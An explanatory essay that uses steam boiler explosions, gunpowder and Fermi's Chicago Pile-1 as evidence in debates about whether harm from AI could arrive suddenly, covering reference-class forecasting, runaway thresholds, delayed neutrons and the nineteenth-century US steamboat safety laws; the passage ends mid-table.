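# Boiler explosions, gunpowder and nuclear chain reactions as evidence about sudden technological harm

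## What does it mean to judge a new technology by past explosions?

Boilers, gunpowder and nuclear fission have each killed large numbers of people in very little time. A steam boiler heats water into steam under pressure in a closed vessel, and when the metal gives way, the steam escapes all at once. Gunpowder is a mixture that burns fast enough to drive a bullet or break a wall. In fission, the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium splits, releasing energy and neutrons that can split more nuclei. People often use these three cases to think about how a newer technology might go wrong, and that technology is now usually artificial intelligence (AI).

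People who judge a new technology by past explosions mostly want to know whether small harms will come first, so that people can learn from them, or whether the first serious harm will be enormous. Policy depends heavily on the answer. The James Madison Institute's *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026), a think-tank brief, describes the American habit "from the steamboat to the railroad" as trying first and regulating later, with lawmakers dealing with proven harms as they turn up. That approach works if the early harms are survivable. But Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised runaway in which AI systems improve AI research, which yields better AI systems, would leave no time for "slow trial and error".

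Past explosions seem to be evidence about sudden harm from new technology. The kind of evidence they provide depends on how someone uses them and what that person means by "sudden".

### Rates and mechanisms

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Most guessed about two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other such teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's, said that roughly 40 percent of those teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years,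 and nobody ever used the book.

The other curriculum teams are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one and uses to estimate a rate or form an expectation. The 40 percent is a *base rate*, the share of cases in the class that had the outcome (here, giving up). A forecaster takes the *outside view* by judging the textbook by how the other teams turned out, and the *inside view* by judging it by its own particulars, such as the chapters done and the chapters still to write.

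The two views can be combined. Fox also thought that this team was slightly below average, which makes the forecast slightly worse than the base rate. Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate, then adjusting for what is special about the case. He also admits that the accuracy of Fox's answer was surely a fluke, and that the method depends on a well-chosen reference class. That condition is demanding because any case belongs to many classes, and the rate changes with the class.

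Planners of ordinary projects often have plenty of earlier projects to look at. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference class forecasting alongside their traditional methods. Someone judging a new kind of weapon or machine may have only a handful of cases, and may have heard of them because they went badly. Fox, by contrast, could give a failure rate because he remembered both the teams that finished and the teams that gave up.

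AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses history as Fox did. The group looked for single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. It had verified around five, knew of several other likely ones, and concluded that the base rate of such advances across all technologies is extremely low. It then asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, has some feature that should raise the estimate. It found none of the usual arguments convincing, though it calls the question open.

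A past case can also suggest a mechanism. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes Chicago Pile-1, the stack of graphite and uranium in which the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction in 1942. The reaction depended on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers. The behavior of 56 layers was therefore a poor guide to the behavior of 57, because a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 lead to opposite outcomes.

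Fermi's atomic pile proves that a small, smooth change in a cause can tip a process from fading to growing. As a single case, it can't show how often technologies behave this way, and Yudkowsky doesn't use it for that. Anyone applying the lesson to a new technology has to show that it contains the mechanism that produced the change in the pile. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison with self-improving AI inexact, since a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code over and over, whereas a neutron can go on splitting identical atoms. A reader commenting under his essay objected more sharply that Fermi could predict from a precise model what would happen at layer 57, while a general reminder that thresholds exist does not show where a sceptic's forecast about AI goes wrong.

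A rate based on past explosions misleads if the class is badly chosen or the list of cases is incomplete, while an analogy of mechanism misleads if the new technology lacks the mechanism, however many past cases there are. People often present such an analogy as a lesson of history, but it is inside-view reasoning because it is a claim about causes. *Inside/Outside View* notes that "outside view" can now mean more than forecasting from a class of similar cases. Here the term has only that narrower meaning.

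### Four senses of "sudden"

The word "sudden" covers at least four things, and a technology can be sudden in one sense while being entirely gradual in another.

A *runaway* happens when one device or process goes from quiet to violent faster than people can respond. A boiler that bursts in a mill and kills the stoker is a runaway, but the explosion doesn't improve the steam engine, kill an unusual number of people, or give any country an advantage over another. Such explosions were common in the nineteenth century (Budimir, 2025, *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*).

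A process can grow exponentially and still be under control. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, reports that the radioactivity in Fermi's experiment doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes before he shut the pile down. That is fourteen doublings, or a rise of about 16,000-fold, but two minutes is ample time to push in a control rod. According to the supplement, Fermi would have lost control of the reaction if k had been about 0.65 percent higher. He knew that margin in advance and stayed well inside it.

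A *performance jump* is a sudden rise in some measure of what a technology can do, far above its past trend. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If engines had been gaining ten horsepower a year and a new design added fifty at once, that would be a five-year jump. AI Impacts gives the example of computer chess, where ratings in 2007 rose at once by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. This jump was smaller than the ten-year jumps the group counts as rare, but it shows that a technology can improve suddenly without hurting anyone.

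A *harm jump* is a single event that does far more damage than any earlier event of its kind, as happened with American steamboats. In April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded together just after the boat left the dock at Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. In April 1865, a boiler exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review, puts the dead at over 1,700, and Budimir gives estimates from 1,500 to over 1,800. Even the lowest figure is about ten times the toll of the *Moselle*.

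The steamboat *Sultana* had a badly repaired boiler, which exploded in the same way other boilers had. The death toll was much higher because of the fire that followed and because more than 2,400 people were on board, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. The disaster also doesn't fit neatly into a choice between early warning and a first enormous harm. Earlier steamboat explosions had provided decades of warning, and Congress had passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852, but these did not prevent an enormous harm.

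The last sense, a *decisive lead*, means that being a few years ahead in a technology is enough to overpower all rivals. This is hard to illustrate from history, but suppose two countries improve their rifles along the same smooth curve, one always five years ahead, and the better rifle wins every battle. The leading country can conquer the other even though no measure of performance ever jumped, no device went out of control, and no single battle was worse than those before it. AI Impacts thinks that a decisive advantage arguably does require a large jump in performance. That may be right in practice, since smooth progress usually leaves the follower with weapons nearly as good. But it depends on how much a small edge matters in a fight, which needs its own evidence.

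Set against these four senses, the three technologies come out quite differently.

| | Runaway | Performance jump | Harm jump | Decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steam boilers** | Yes: a boiler bursts in an instant | No: steamboats took decades to become profitable | Yes, with the *Sultana* in 1865 | No known case |
| **Gunpowder** | Yes: nobody can stop a charge once it is burning | No: early guns were worse than crossbows and improved step by step | Not from the first guns | Not established |
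| **Atomic bomb** | Yes, inside each bomb | Yes: about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, by 1945 | Yes for a single bomb; doubtful for a single air raid | No: four years as the only nuclear power did not let the United States overpower the Soviet Union |

All three technologies are called explosive because they can run away, but only the bomb made a sudden jump in performance. Knowing that a technology can explode is therefore weak evidence about whether its performance will jump as it develops. The bomb is the easiest of the three to misuse as evidence because it did both. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) warns readers who half-remember that AI resembles nuclear weapons not to conclude that AI is especially likely to arrive abruptly.

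### Who cites these cases, and for what

Those who expect AI to advance suddenly cite the nuclear chain reaction. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that self-reinforcing improvement can have a threshold, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* adds that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood neutrons. They take the idea of runaway growth from the 1942 experiment, and their case doesn't depend on the bomb being far more powerful than TNT.

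People who expect gradual change cite steam engines, guns and electricity as precedents. Bhide (2024) places AI among technologies that evolved slowly through the efforts of a great many people, listing steam engines first, and denies that AI is much like nuclear weapons. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on the economy and society will take decades. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but say that somebody still has to turn a method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories saw large gains only once their owners had redesigned them.

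These are good reasons to doubt that a technology will transform an economy quickly, but much weaker reasons to think it can't do great damage suddenly. Steam power also spread slowly, and a boiler explosion still destroyed the *Sultana* more than half a century after Robert Fulton's steamboat first ran on the Hudson.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats guns as the normal case of technological progress and nuclear weapons as the exception. The essay argues that progress is usually smooth because most technologies combine many small inventions and still work tolerably with a few of them missing. Progress jumps when hardly anyone is working on the problem, or when physics allows no half-working version, as with a fission bomb. According to the essay, if AI improves smoothly, however fast, serious problems should appear before the most powerful systems do. That would give earlier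 warning, but those first problems might already be bad enough to threaten human survival.

Those who want inspection and regulation cite boiler explosions. Leveson (1992) drew the comparison with software in *High-pressure steam engines and computer software*, long before the current debate about AI. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* proposes the federal Steamboat Inspection Service, which Congress set up in 1871, as a model for a central AI regulator. The James Madison Institute cites the same steamboats as evidence that the country did well by trying things before regulating them. Both sides agree that the accidents came before the effective rules, but they disagree about whether that was a failure or an acceptable tradeoff.

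*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* argues that inspectors are of little use when nobody understands the thing they are inspecting. The pile had no rulebook or containment building and stood inside a major city, and Chicago stayed safe because Fermi knew the physics. The steamboat laws partly support this argument. The act of 1838 told inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe without defining "safe", and it did little good. The act of 1852 gave them a specific test, filling the boiler with water under pressure to see whether it held.

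## Why do some processes explode while others only grow?

The water test of 1852 suited boilers because a boiler explodes when its shell gives way, and inspectors can test a shell's strength by putting it under pressure. In gunpowder and uranium, by contrast, the reaction spreads as each burning grain or splitting nucleus sets off others, and the result depends on how many it sets off and how quickly.

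### Boilers

Water boils at 100 °C at normal air pressure, and at higher temperatures under higher pressure. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, a short history of pressure vessels, puts the usual ceiling for nineteenth-century boilers at about ten atmospheres, where water boils at around 180 °C. The water stays liquid as long as the shell holds. If the shell tears open, the pressure drops almost at once to that of the outside air, leaving the water superheated, about 80 degrees above its new boiling point. Part of it flashes to steam, drawing the necessary heat from the rest, which cools to 100 °C.

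A rough calculation shows how much steam this makes. Cooling a kilogram of water from 180 °C to 100 °C frees about 340 kilojoules, and turning a kilogram of water at 100 °C into steam takes about 2,260, so around 15 percent of the water flashes into steam. Steam at atmospheric pressure takes up some 1,600 times the space of the water it came from, so a boiler holding one tonne of water produces about 250 cubic metres of steam, enough to fill a small house. Thomson correctly attributes the force of a boiler explosion to the sudden release of high-pressure steam, but most of that steam forms only after the boiler breaks.

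A boiler explosion doesn't need a chain reaction. The fire has already put all the energy into the water, and the water stops flashing to steam once it has cooled to 100 °C. Anyone who knows the water's weight and temperature can calculate the most damage the steam can do, but not how many people will be nearby or whether the wreck will catch fire.

The shell can fail in two ways. The pressure may rise too far, as when uncontrolled heating drives it up until the boiler bursts, the case that Hult, in *The Dangerous Steam Engine*, describes. Or the shell may weaken until ordinary pressure is enough. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is roughly

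σ = pr/t

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the plate. If corrosion eats away a quarter of the thickness, the stress goes up by a third with no change in the pressure gauge. The repairers of the *Sultana*, according to Thomson, cut out a bulged section of plate and riveted a thinner piece over the gap.

Cracks make a boiler fail abruptly. Rivet holes concentrate the stress, and each time the boiler heats up and cools down, a crack at the edge of a hole can lengthen slightly. Past a certain length, the stretched metal around the crack releases more energy than it takes to tear the plate further, and the crack keeps growing without any added load. The boiler's threshold is therefore in its metal, where damage can build slowly for years before an explosion that lasts less than a second.

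### Gunpowder

Gunpowder is a mixture of charcoal, sulphur and saltpetre (potassium nitrate). The saltpetre supplies oxygen, so the powder can burn without air. At room temperature the ingredients react so slowly that the powder keeps for years. A spark heats one grain until it burns. The burning grain gives off hot gas and glowing particles, which heat the grains around it. The spark supplies a tiny share of the energy.

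An ignition threshold exists because heat production and heat loss respond differently to temperature. Chemical reactions speed up steeply as they get hotter, doubling in speed with every ten degrees by a common rule of thumb, while heat loss rises only in proportion to the temperature difference between the material and its surroundings. In an invented example, a heap of self-heating material sits in a room at 20 °C. It produces 5 watts of heat at room temperature, and its output doubles with every ten degrees it warms. It loses 2 watts for every degree it is warmer than the room.

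| Temperature of the heap | Heat made (watts) | Heat lost (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 5 | 0 |
| 30 °C | 10 | 20 |
| 40 °C | 20 | 40 |
| 50 °C | 40 | 60 |
| 60 °C | 80 | 80 |
| 70 °C | 160 | 100 |

Left alone, this heap warms to about 23 °C and stays there. If someone heats it to 50 °C, it loses more heat than it makes and cools down again. Above 60 °C it makes more heat than it loses, so it gets hotter and makes heat even faster, a process called thermal runaway. The change happens at 60 °C because the curves for heat production and heat loss cross there, though both curves are smooth.

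The heap's size also matters, because its whole volume makes heat but only its surface loses it. A heap twice as wide in every direction makes eight times as much heat at a given temperature but loses only four times as much. With the same invented numbers, its threshold is 40 °C instead of 60 °C. If its dimensions double again, it makes more heat than it loses at every temperature, so it warms from room temperature until it catches fire. Haystacks and coal piles sometimes ignite this way, without a spark.

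Even past the threshold, how fast the burning spreads depends on how the powder is arranged. In a thin line, each bit lights only the next, so the flame moves at a steady pace and the chain reaction doesn't grow. In a loose heap, the flame spreads in all directions and the amount of burning powder rises quickly. In a closed gun barrel, the trapped gas also raises the pressure, which makes the powder burn faster and produce more gas. Because of this feedback, a handful of powder that only flares up on the ground can burst an iron pipe.

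Chemists class even a gunpowder explosion as burning, or *deflagration*. Heat carries the reaction from grain to grain, more slowly than sound would travel through the material. In a *detonation*, a shock wave faster than sound squeezes the material so hard that it heats up and reacts at once, and the energy released keeps the shock going. TNT detonates at nearly seven kilometres per second, while gunpowder burns at several hundred metres per second at most. Gunpowder therefore needs a container or a borehole to do serious damage, whereas a detonating explosive can shatter a boulder just by lying on it.

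### Neutrons

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release two or three new ones. Most of these neutrons don't cause another fission. Some escape through the surface, and others are absorbed by uranium-238, the more common kind of uranium, or by the graphite and any impurities in it. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If a fission releases 2.2 neutrons on average, k is 1 when about 45 percent of them do so.

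The number of neutrons after a time t is then

N(t) = N₀ k^(t/l)

where N₀ is the number at the start and l is the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next. Dividing t by l gives the number of generations that fit into the time, and each of them multiplies the population by k. With k at 2, ten generations multiply it by 1,024. With k at one half, they divide it by the same amount. At exactly 1 the population holds steady, and engineers call the reactor *critical*. Above 1 the formula allows any speed of growth, depending on l.

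The size of the pile matters for the same reason as the size of the heap. Fission makes neutrons throughout the volume, and they leak out through the surface. But some mixtures will never react, however large they are. In *Neutronic Reactor*, the patent he filed with the physicist Leo Szilard in 1944, Fermi (1955) calculated that a blend of fine uranium oxide powder and pure graphite would have a factor of only about 0.785 even if it were infinitely large and leaked no neutrons. With the same ingredients, gathering the oxide into lumps raised the figure to about 1.04, because uranium-238 then absorbed fewer neutrons as they slowed down. The patent calls enlarging a pile step by step, without knowing this factor accurately, "an expensive gamble with no assurance of success".

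### Chicago Pile-1 in numbers

On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team pulled out the last of the strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, that had been holding the reaction down. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, his own account of the experiment, which the government kept secret until 1951, gives k as about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. At that value the number of neutrons doubles in

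ln 2 / ln 1.0006 ≈ 1,156 generations.

How long 1,156 generations last depends almost entirely on a small minority of neutrons.

Nearly all the neutrons from a fission come out at once and are called *prompt* neutrons. The fragments of the split nucleus release the rest, called *delayed* neutrons, later as they decay. Ionactive's *Criticality and delayed neutrons* gives the example of bromine-87, a fragment with a half-life of about 55 seconds. The US Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, part of a training handbook for reactor staff, gives the delayed share for uranium-235 as 0.65 percent.

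Another chapter of the handbook, the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), works through an example reactor in which a prompt generation lasts 0.00005 seconds and a delayed one 12.5 seconds. The average is

l = 0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds.

The one neutron in about 150 that is delayed makes the average generation some 1,600 times longer. At Fermi's k of 1.0006, the reaction doubles every 1,156 generations. With an average generation of 0.0813 seconds, that takes about 94 seconds. If every neutron had been prompt and k had been the same, a generation would have lasted 0.00005 seconds and the reaction would have doubled in about 0.06 seconds. Fourteen doublings would then have taken 0.8 seconds, less than the roughly two seconds Fermi's safety rods needed to drop into the pile.

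These constants are not those of Chicago Pile-1, and each neutron generation probably lasts longer in a large graphite pile. But even if prompt generations were twenty times as long, the reaction would still double in little more than a second, too fast for anyone to control by moving a rod by hand.

*If Anyone Builds It* describes fourteen doublings at two minutes each, which doesn't fit Fermi's figures very well. Fermi wrote that with all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled roughly every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes, the time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.718). *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, described the relaxation time as the doubling time, and that mistake may be the source of the two-minute figure. A fuller calculation, which treats the handbook's six groups of delayed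 neutrons separately instead of averaging them, gives a doubling time of about 75 seconds and a relaxation time of about 108 seconds, both close to Fermi's rounded numbers.

The twenty-eight minutes are doubtful as well, at least as a period of steady doubling. OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, puts the start of the reaction at 3:25 p.m. and Fermi's order to put the emergency rod back in at 3:53. But Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile ran critical for only four and a half minutes. Doubling every minute for twenty-eight minutes would multiply the intensity by about 270 million, and the first run stopped at about half a watt. Fermi's formula for converting neutron counts into power gives roughly three thousandths of a watt for the pile a few layers earlier, when it wasn't yet critical. Growing from that to half a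 watt takes only seven or eight doublings. The reaction may have grown more slowly for part of the time, with a rod still partly in, or it may not have been growing the whole time. The 16,000-fold figure illustrates what fourteen doublings do, but it is a doubtful measurement of how much the reaction grew.

Delayed neutrons keep a chain reaction slow only while the reaction needs them to sustain itself. In Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006, so the prompt neutrons alone multiplied by 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, per generation. Chains of prompt neutrons therefore died out, and growth had to wait for the delayed ones. If k reaches 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. Engineers call this point *prompt critical*, and it lies about 0.65 percent above critical. They call the distance between the two points one dollar, so Fermi's pile was about nine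 cents above critical.

The Department of Energy's *Stable Period Equation* (1993) describes prompt critical as a convenient marker for the change from one time scale to another. Neutrons behave the same way on either side of it, but the time scales differ greatly. With the handbook's constants, raising k from 1.0006 to 1.01 cuts the doubling time from about a minute and a half to a hundredth of a second. The department warns that a reactor past prompt critical could increase its power by several thousand percent in less than a second. Such a surge can wreck a reactor and the building around it, but it is not an atomic bomb explosion. A bomb needs concentrated fissile material and uses fast neutrons that graphite hasn't slowed, so its generations are thousands of times shorter.

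Fermi knew about this margin in 1942, but less precisely than we do now. Smyth quotes measurements from May of that year by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, who put the delayed share of neutrons at 1.0 percent, give or take 0.2, which is about one and a half times the modern value. Smyth also describes a typical pile as having a k of 1.01 with every control removed, which by the modern value is well past prompt critical. A single control rod in such a pile changed k by only 0.002, so moving one rod couldn't take the pile from critical to prompt critical. Chicago Pile-1, with a k of 1.0006, was well within the margin on either figure.

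### Testing below the threshold

A pile with k below 1 still produces neutrons. Now and then a uranium nucleus splits spontaneously, and each stray neutron starts a short chain. Counting the first neutron, the average chain contains

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The count shoots up as the threshold gets close, and Fermi's team used this to find the threshold before they reached it. Every night during construction they left a piece of indium foil near the middle of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it.

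| Layers built | Foil count per minute (A) | Effective radius squared, divided by A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | rises without limit | none |

The middle column is hard to extrapolate because it rises towards infinity. The last column falls towards zero, so Fermi could extend the curve to find the critical layer, the 56th, while the pile was still safely below it. Even a straight line through the readings at 36 and 45 layers gives layer 53, which is only three layers too early. Yudkowsky's point that 56 layers were a poor guide to 57 therefore holds for someone who only looks at whether the reaction dies away, but not for someone who knows what to plot and can see the change coming many layers ahead.

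The team needed those readings. They had tested the different arrangements of uranium and graphite separately beforehand, and Fermi later concluded that those tests had underestimated the multiplication by about 0.003 or 0.004, roughly half the distance from critical to prompt critical. According to Smyth, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for. Any argument that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it in advance has to include that he understood it well enough to take measurements as he went, and that he needed them to correct his estimates.

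Readings below the threshold couldn't show how a pile would behave at high power. Fermi ran this one at half a watt and, ten days later, at about 200 watts. He went no higher because of the radiation reaching people outside the building. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which an unknown effect of a strong neutron flux pushes k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can throw in more cadmium. This did not happen, but the counts from 54 layers could not have ruled it out.

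The bomb was harder to test on a small scale, because fissile material below the critical mass doesn't produce an atomic explosion. Smyth explains that the physicists at Los Alamos had to combine measurements on minute samples with theory to estimate what a whole bomb would do. They could also approach the bomb's conditions gradually. In one experiment, they built a small reactor containing hydrogen, which slows neutrons, and rebuilt it several times with less hydrogen, so that fast neutrons caused more and more of the fissions. This let them check parts of the theory without setting off an explosion.

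Gunpowder is easier to test in one respect, because even a pinch of it burns. A small trial shows whether a batch ignites and how much heat it gives, but not what it does in a sealed barrel, where rising pressure makes it burn faster. Self-heating is harder to catch in a small trial. The hypothetical heap that settles at 23 °C looks safe, even though a heap four times as wide would set itself on fire. To predict that fire, the tester has to measure how fast heat production rises with temperature and then calculate what happens at the larger size.

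Inspectors can use cold water to test a boiler above its working pressure without risking an explosion. Cold water barely compresses and doesn't flash to steam, so a shell that fails the test splits and leaks. A shell that passes was strong enough on that day, but the test can't show how fast a crack will grow afterwards, and a visual inspection may miss the crack altogether. The old standby boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, was inspected in December 1904. On 20 March 1905 it exploded and went up through three floors and the roof. Thomson puts the dead at 58, and the official explanation was a hidden defect.

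## What do boiler explosions show about how a dangerous technology becomes safer?

The Grover factory boiler exploded a century after engineers started building boilers for high-pressure steam. James Watt, whose patent covered the leading British steam engine until 1800, kept his engines close to atmospheric pressure, partly because he thought anything higher was too dangerous. After the patent expired, Richard Trevithick in Cornwall and Oliver Evans in Philadelphia built engines that ran at several times that pressure and got more power from a smaller machine. In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers burst at Greenwich and killed several men. He gave his later engines two safety valves, one of them out of the operator's reach. According to the engineer Edward Marten's *On Steam Boiler Explosions and their Records* (1866), Parliament took up the subject in 1817, after a deadly explosion in London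 in 1815.

High-pressure engines spread fastest on the western rivers of the United States (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries). *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that these crude, powerful engines suited a region with plenty of firewood and little capital or skilled labour. In June 1816, during a trial run of the *Washington* near Marietta, Ohio, the end of a boiler blew off and drenched the crew in scalding water as they gathered at the stern to haul in an anchor. This was the first fatal explosion on an American steamboat. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, counts 185 more boats that blew up on western waters over the next three decades, and 45 in the rest of the country.

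People proposed sensible remedies almost at once. In 1817 a panel set up by the Philadelphia city council recommended fitting every steamboat with two safety valves, one of them locked, and testing boilers under pressure, as gunmakers tested barrels. The city sent the proposals to the state legislature, which ignored them. Congress put both ideas into law 35 years later.

In 1824 a boiler on the *Aetna* exploded in New York Harbor and killed 13 people. Members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they had almost no information about why boilers burst and dropped the matter. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826, and other states followed, though a state could regulate only trips within its own borders.

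On 24 February 1830 a boiler of the *Helen McGregor* burst as she was about to leave Memphis. About sixty people died, roughly half of them from scalding. Congress asked Treasury Secretary Samuel Ingham to investigate. He sent out two men, but steamboat owners and officers told them that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying the question. He offered the institute money, which historians generally count as the first federal grant for research.

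### What the Franklin Institute found

Alexander Dallas Bache, the professor who led the experiments, put their cost at about $1,500. His team built two small boilers to test existing theories about boiler explosions. One was a glass cylinder with brass ends, fourteen inches long, and the other was iron, three feet long, and set in a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges.

The experiments ruled out a popular theory that water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Red-hot iron can free some hydrogen from steam, but the iron takes up the oxygen, so no explosive mixture forms.

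Every steamboat engineer knew that boilers tended to explode when the water was low. Another theory held that the exposed metal grew so hot that any fresh water flashed into steam violently enough to burst the shell. When Bache's team added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and the more water they added, the further it fell. (In the historian John Burke's account of the theory, the water flashes in hot steam and not on hot metal, but the result was the same.) Low water is dangerous because the fire weakens metal that the water no longer covers. The engineers were right to treat low water as a warning sign but wrong about the cause, and anyone who believed in flashing had a reason not to refill a boiler that was running dry.

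The team also showed that a gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler. They took one to an abandoned quarry outside Philadelphia and raised the pressure slowly until it exploded. Western steamboat men had thought that only a sudden rise could do this.

The team also tested safety devices. French law required steamboats to carry plugs of an alloy that would melt at a set temperature and let the steam out or sound an alarm. The team found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the plug unreliable. Bache put the alloy inside a closed metal tube, which protected it from the pressure but still let heat through. The chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures, which nobody had attempted before in the United States.

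The Franklin Institute published its first report in 1836 and its findings on materials a year later. It recommended that the government inspect and certify boilers, set minimum standards for equipment and crews, and punish those who broke the rules.

Few of the people who ran boilers read any of this. Langlois and colleagues note that only 500 copies were printed separately, and that confusion about the causes of explosions lasted through the 1840s. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts, but not everyone wanted instruction. In December 1850 two boilers of the *Knoxville* exploded at a New Orleans wharf. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a letter from the captain of a nearby boat, who wrote that the *Knoxville*'s engineer had refused that same day to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying he understood his business.

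### The laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871

The Senate passed a steamboat bill in January 1838, but the House did not act on it until after the *Moselle* exploded in April. The law passed in July. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths on the *Moselle* at 151, while *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths.

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required twice-yearly inspections of every boiler. Federal judges chose the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid each one five dollars per inspection. Because inspectors depended on these fees, they had little reason to fail a boiler. They had to give an opinion on whether the boiler was sound, but Congress prescribed no test, so even a conscientious inspector could do little more than look at it. Owners had to employ skilled engineers,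 but nobody licensed engineers or defined the skill required.

Congress also relied on punishment. A crewman whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

In 1852 U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger steamers. Salaried federal inspectors now gave each boiler the water test every year, at one and a half times its working pressure. The law took as its standard a new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron plate, and allowed it to work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. By the formula for stress in a cylinder, the plate then carries

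110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch,

and 13,860 during the test. Inspectors rated weaker boilers lower. They could also lock one safety valve away from the crew, and they had to check that the pumps could feed the boiler while the boat was standing still. Engineers and pilots now needed licences. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

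Some of the new requirements worked badly. Cadwallader Evans, Oliver's son, had invented a "safety guard" that used a melting alloy to warn of an overheating boiler. The Treasury had fitted it to hundreds of steamboats by 1855, although Bernhardt writes that it apparently did not work well. Officials saw it as protection against careless engineers. The engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their own machinery, and their revolt had ended its use by the early 1860s.

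None of this prevented the *Sultana* disaster of 1865. In 1871, the U.S. Congress's *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* extended inspection to almost all steamers, including those that carried only freight, and required licences for captains and mates. Makers of boiler plate had to stamp it with its tested strength. In new boilers with a single row of rivets, the working stress could not exceed a sixth of that strength. For iron that breaks at 50,000 pounds per square inch, this limits the standard boiler to a pressure of about 99 pounds per square inch. The law also forbade passenger steamers to carry more people than their certificate allowed. Crowding was much of the reason the *Sultana* disaster had been so deadly. A board of supervising inspectors could write further rules with the force of law, so the rules could be updated without waiting for another disaster to prompt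 Congress.

### Explosions divided by travel

Judging whether these laws made steamboats safer requires knowing their *exposure*, or how much the boats were used. Langlois and colleagues measure it in person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. They take their figures from Denault's doctoral thesis, which checked newspaper and government counts of explosions against directories of lost boats.

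In 1825 four boats exploded on the western rivers and killed 30 people. In 1860 six exploded and killed 111. Between those years, travel grew from about 50 million person-miles a year to almost 2,800 million, so explosions per person-mile fell about 37-fold and deaths per person-mile about 15-fold, even though the number of deaths nearly quadrupled. The death rate fell less than the explosion rate because boats were carrying more people, and the average explosion killed 18.5 people in 1860, up from 7.5 in 1825.

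The 37-fold and 15-fold falls depend a good deal on the starting year. Explosions killed only four people in 1827, and deaths per person-mile hardly changed between that year and 1860. Longer periods give steadier figures, so the table groups the yearly data from Langlois and colleagues into periods divided at the first two laws.

| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Explosions a year per 100,000 tons of steamboats |
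|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–31 | 4.1 | 31 | 40 | 293 | 20 |
| 1832–38 | 8.7 | 103 | 22 | 257 | 17 |
| 1839–45 | 8.7 | 64 | 10 | 77 | 10 |
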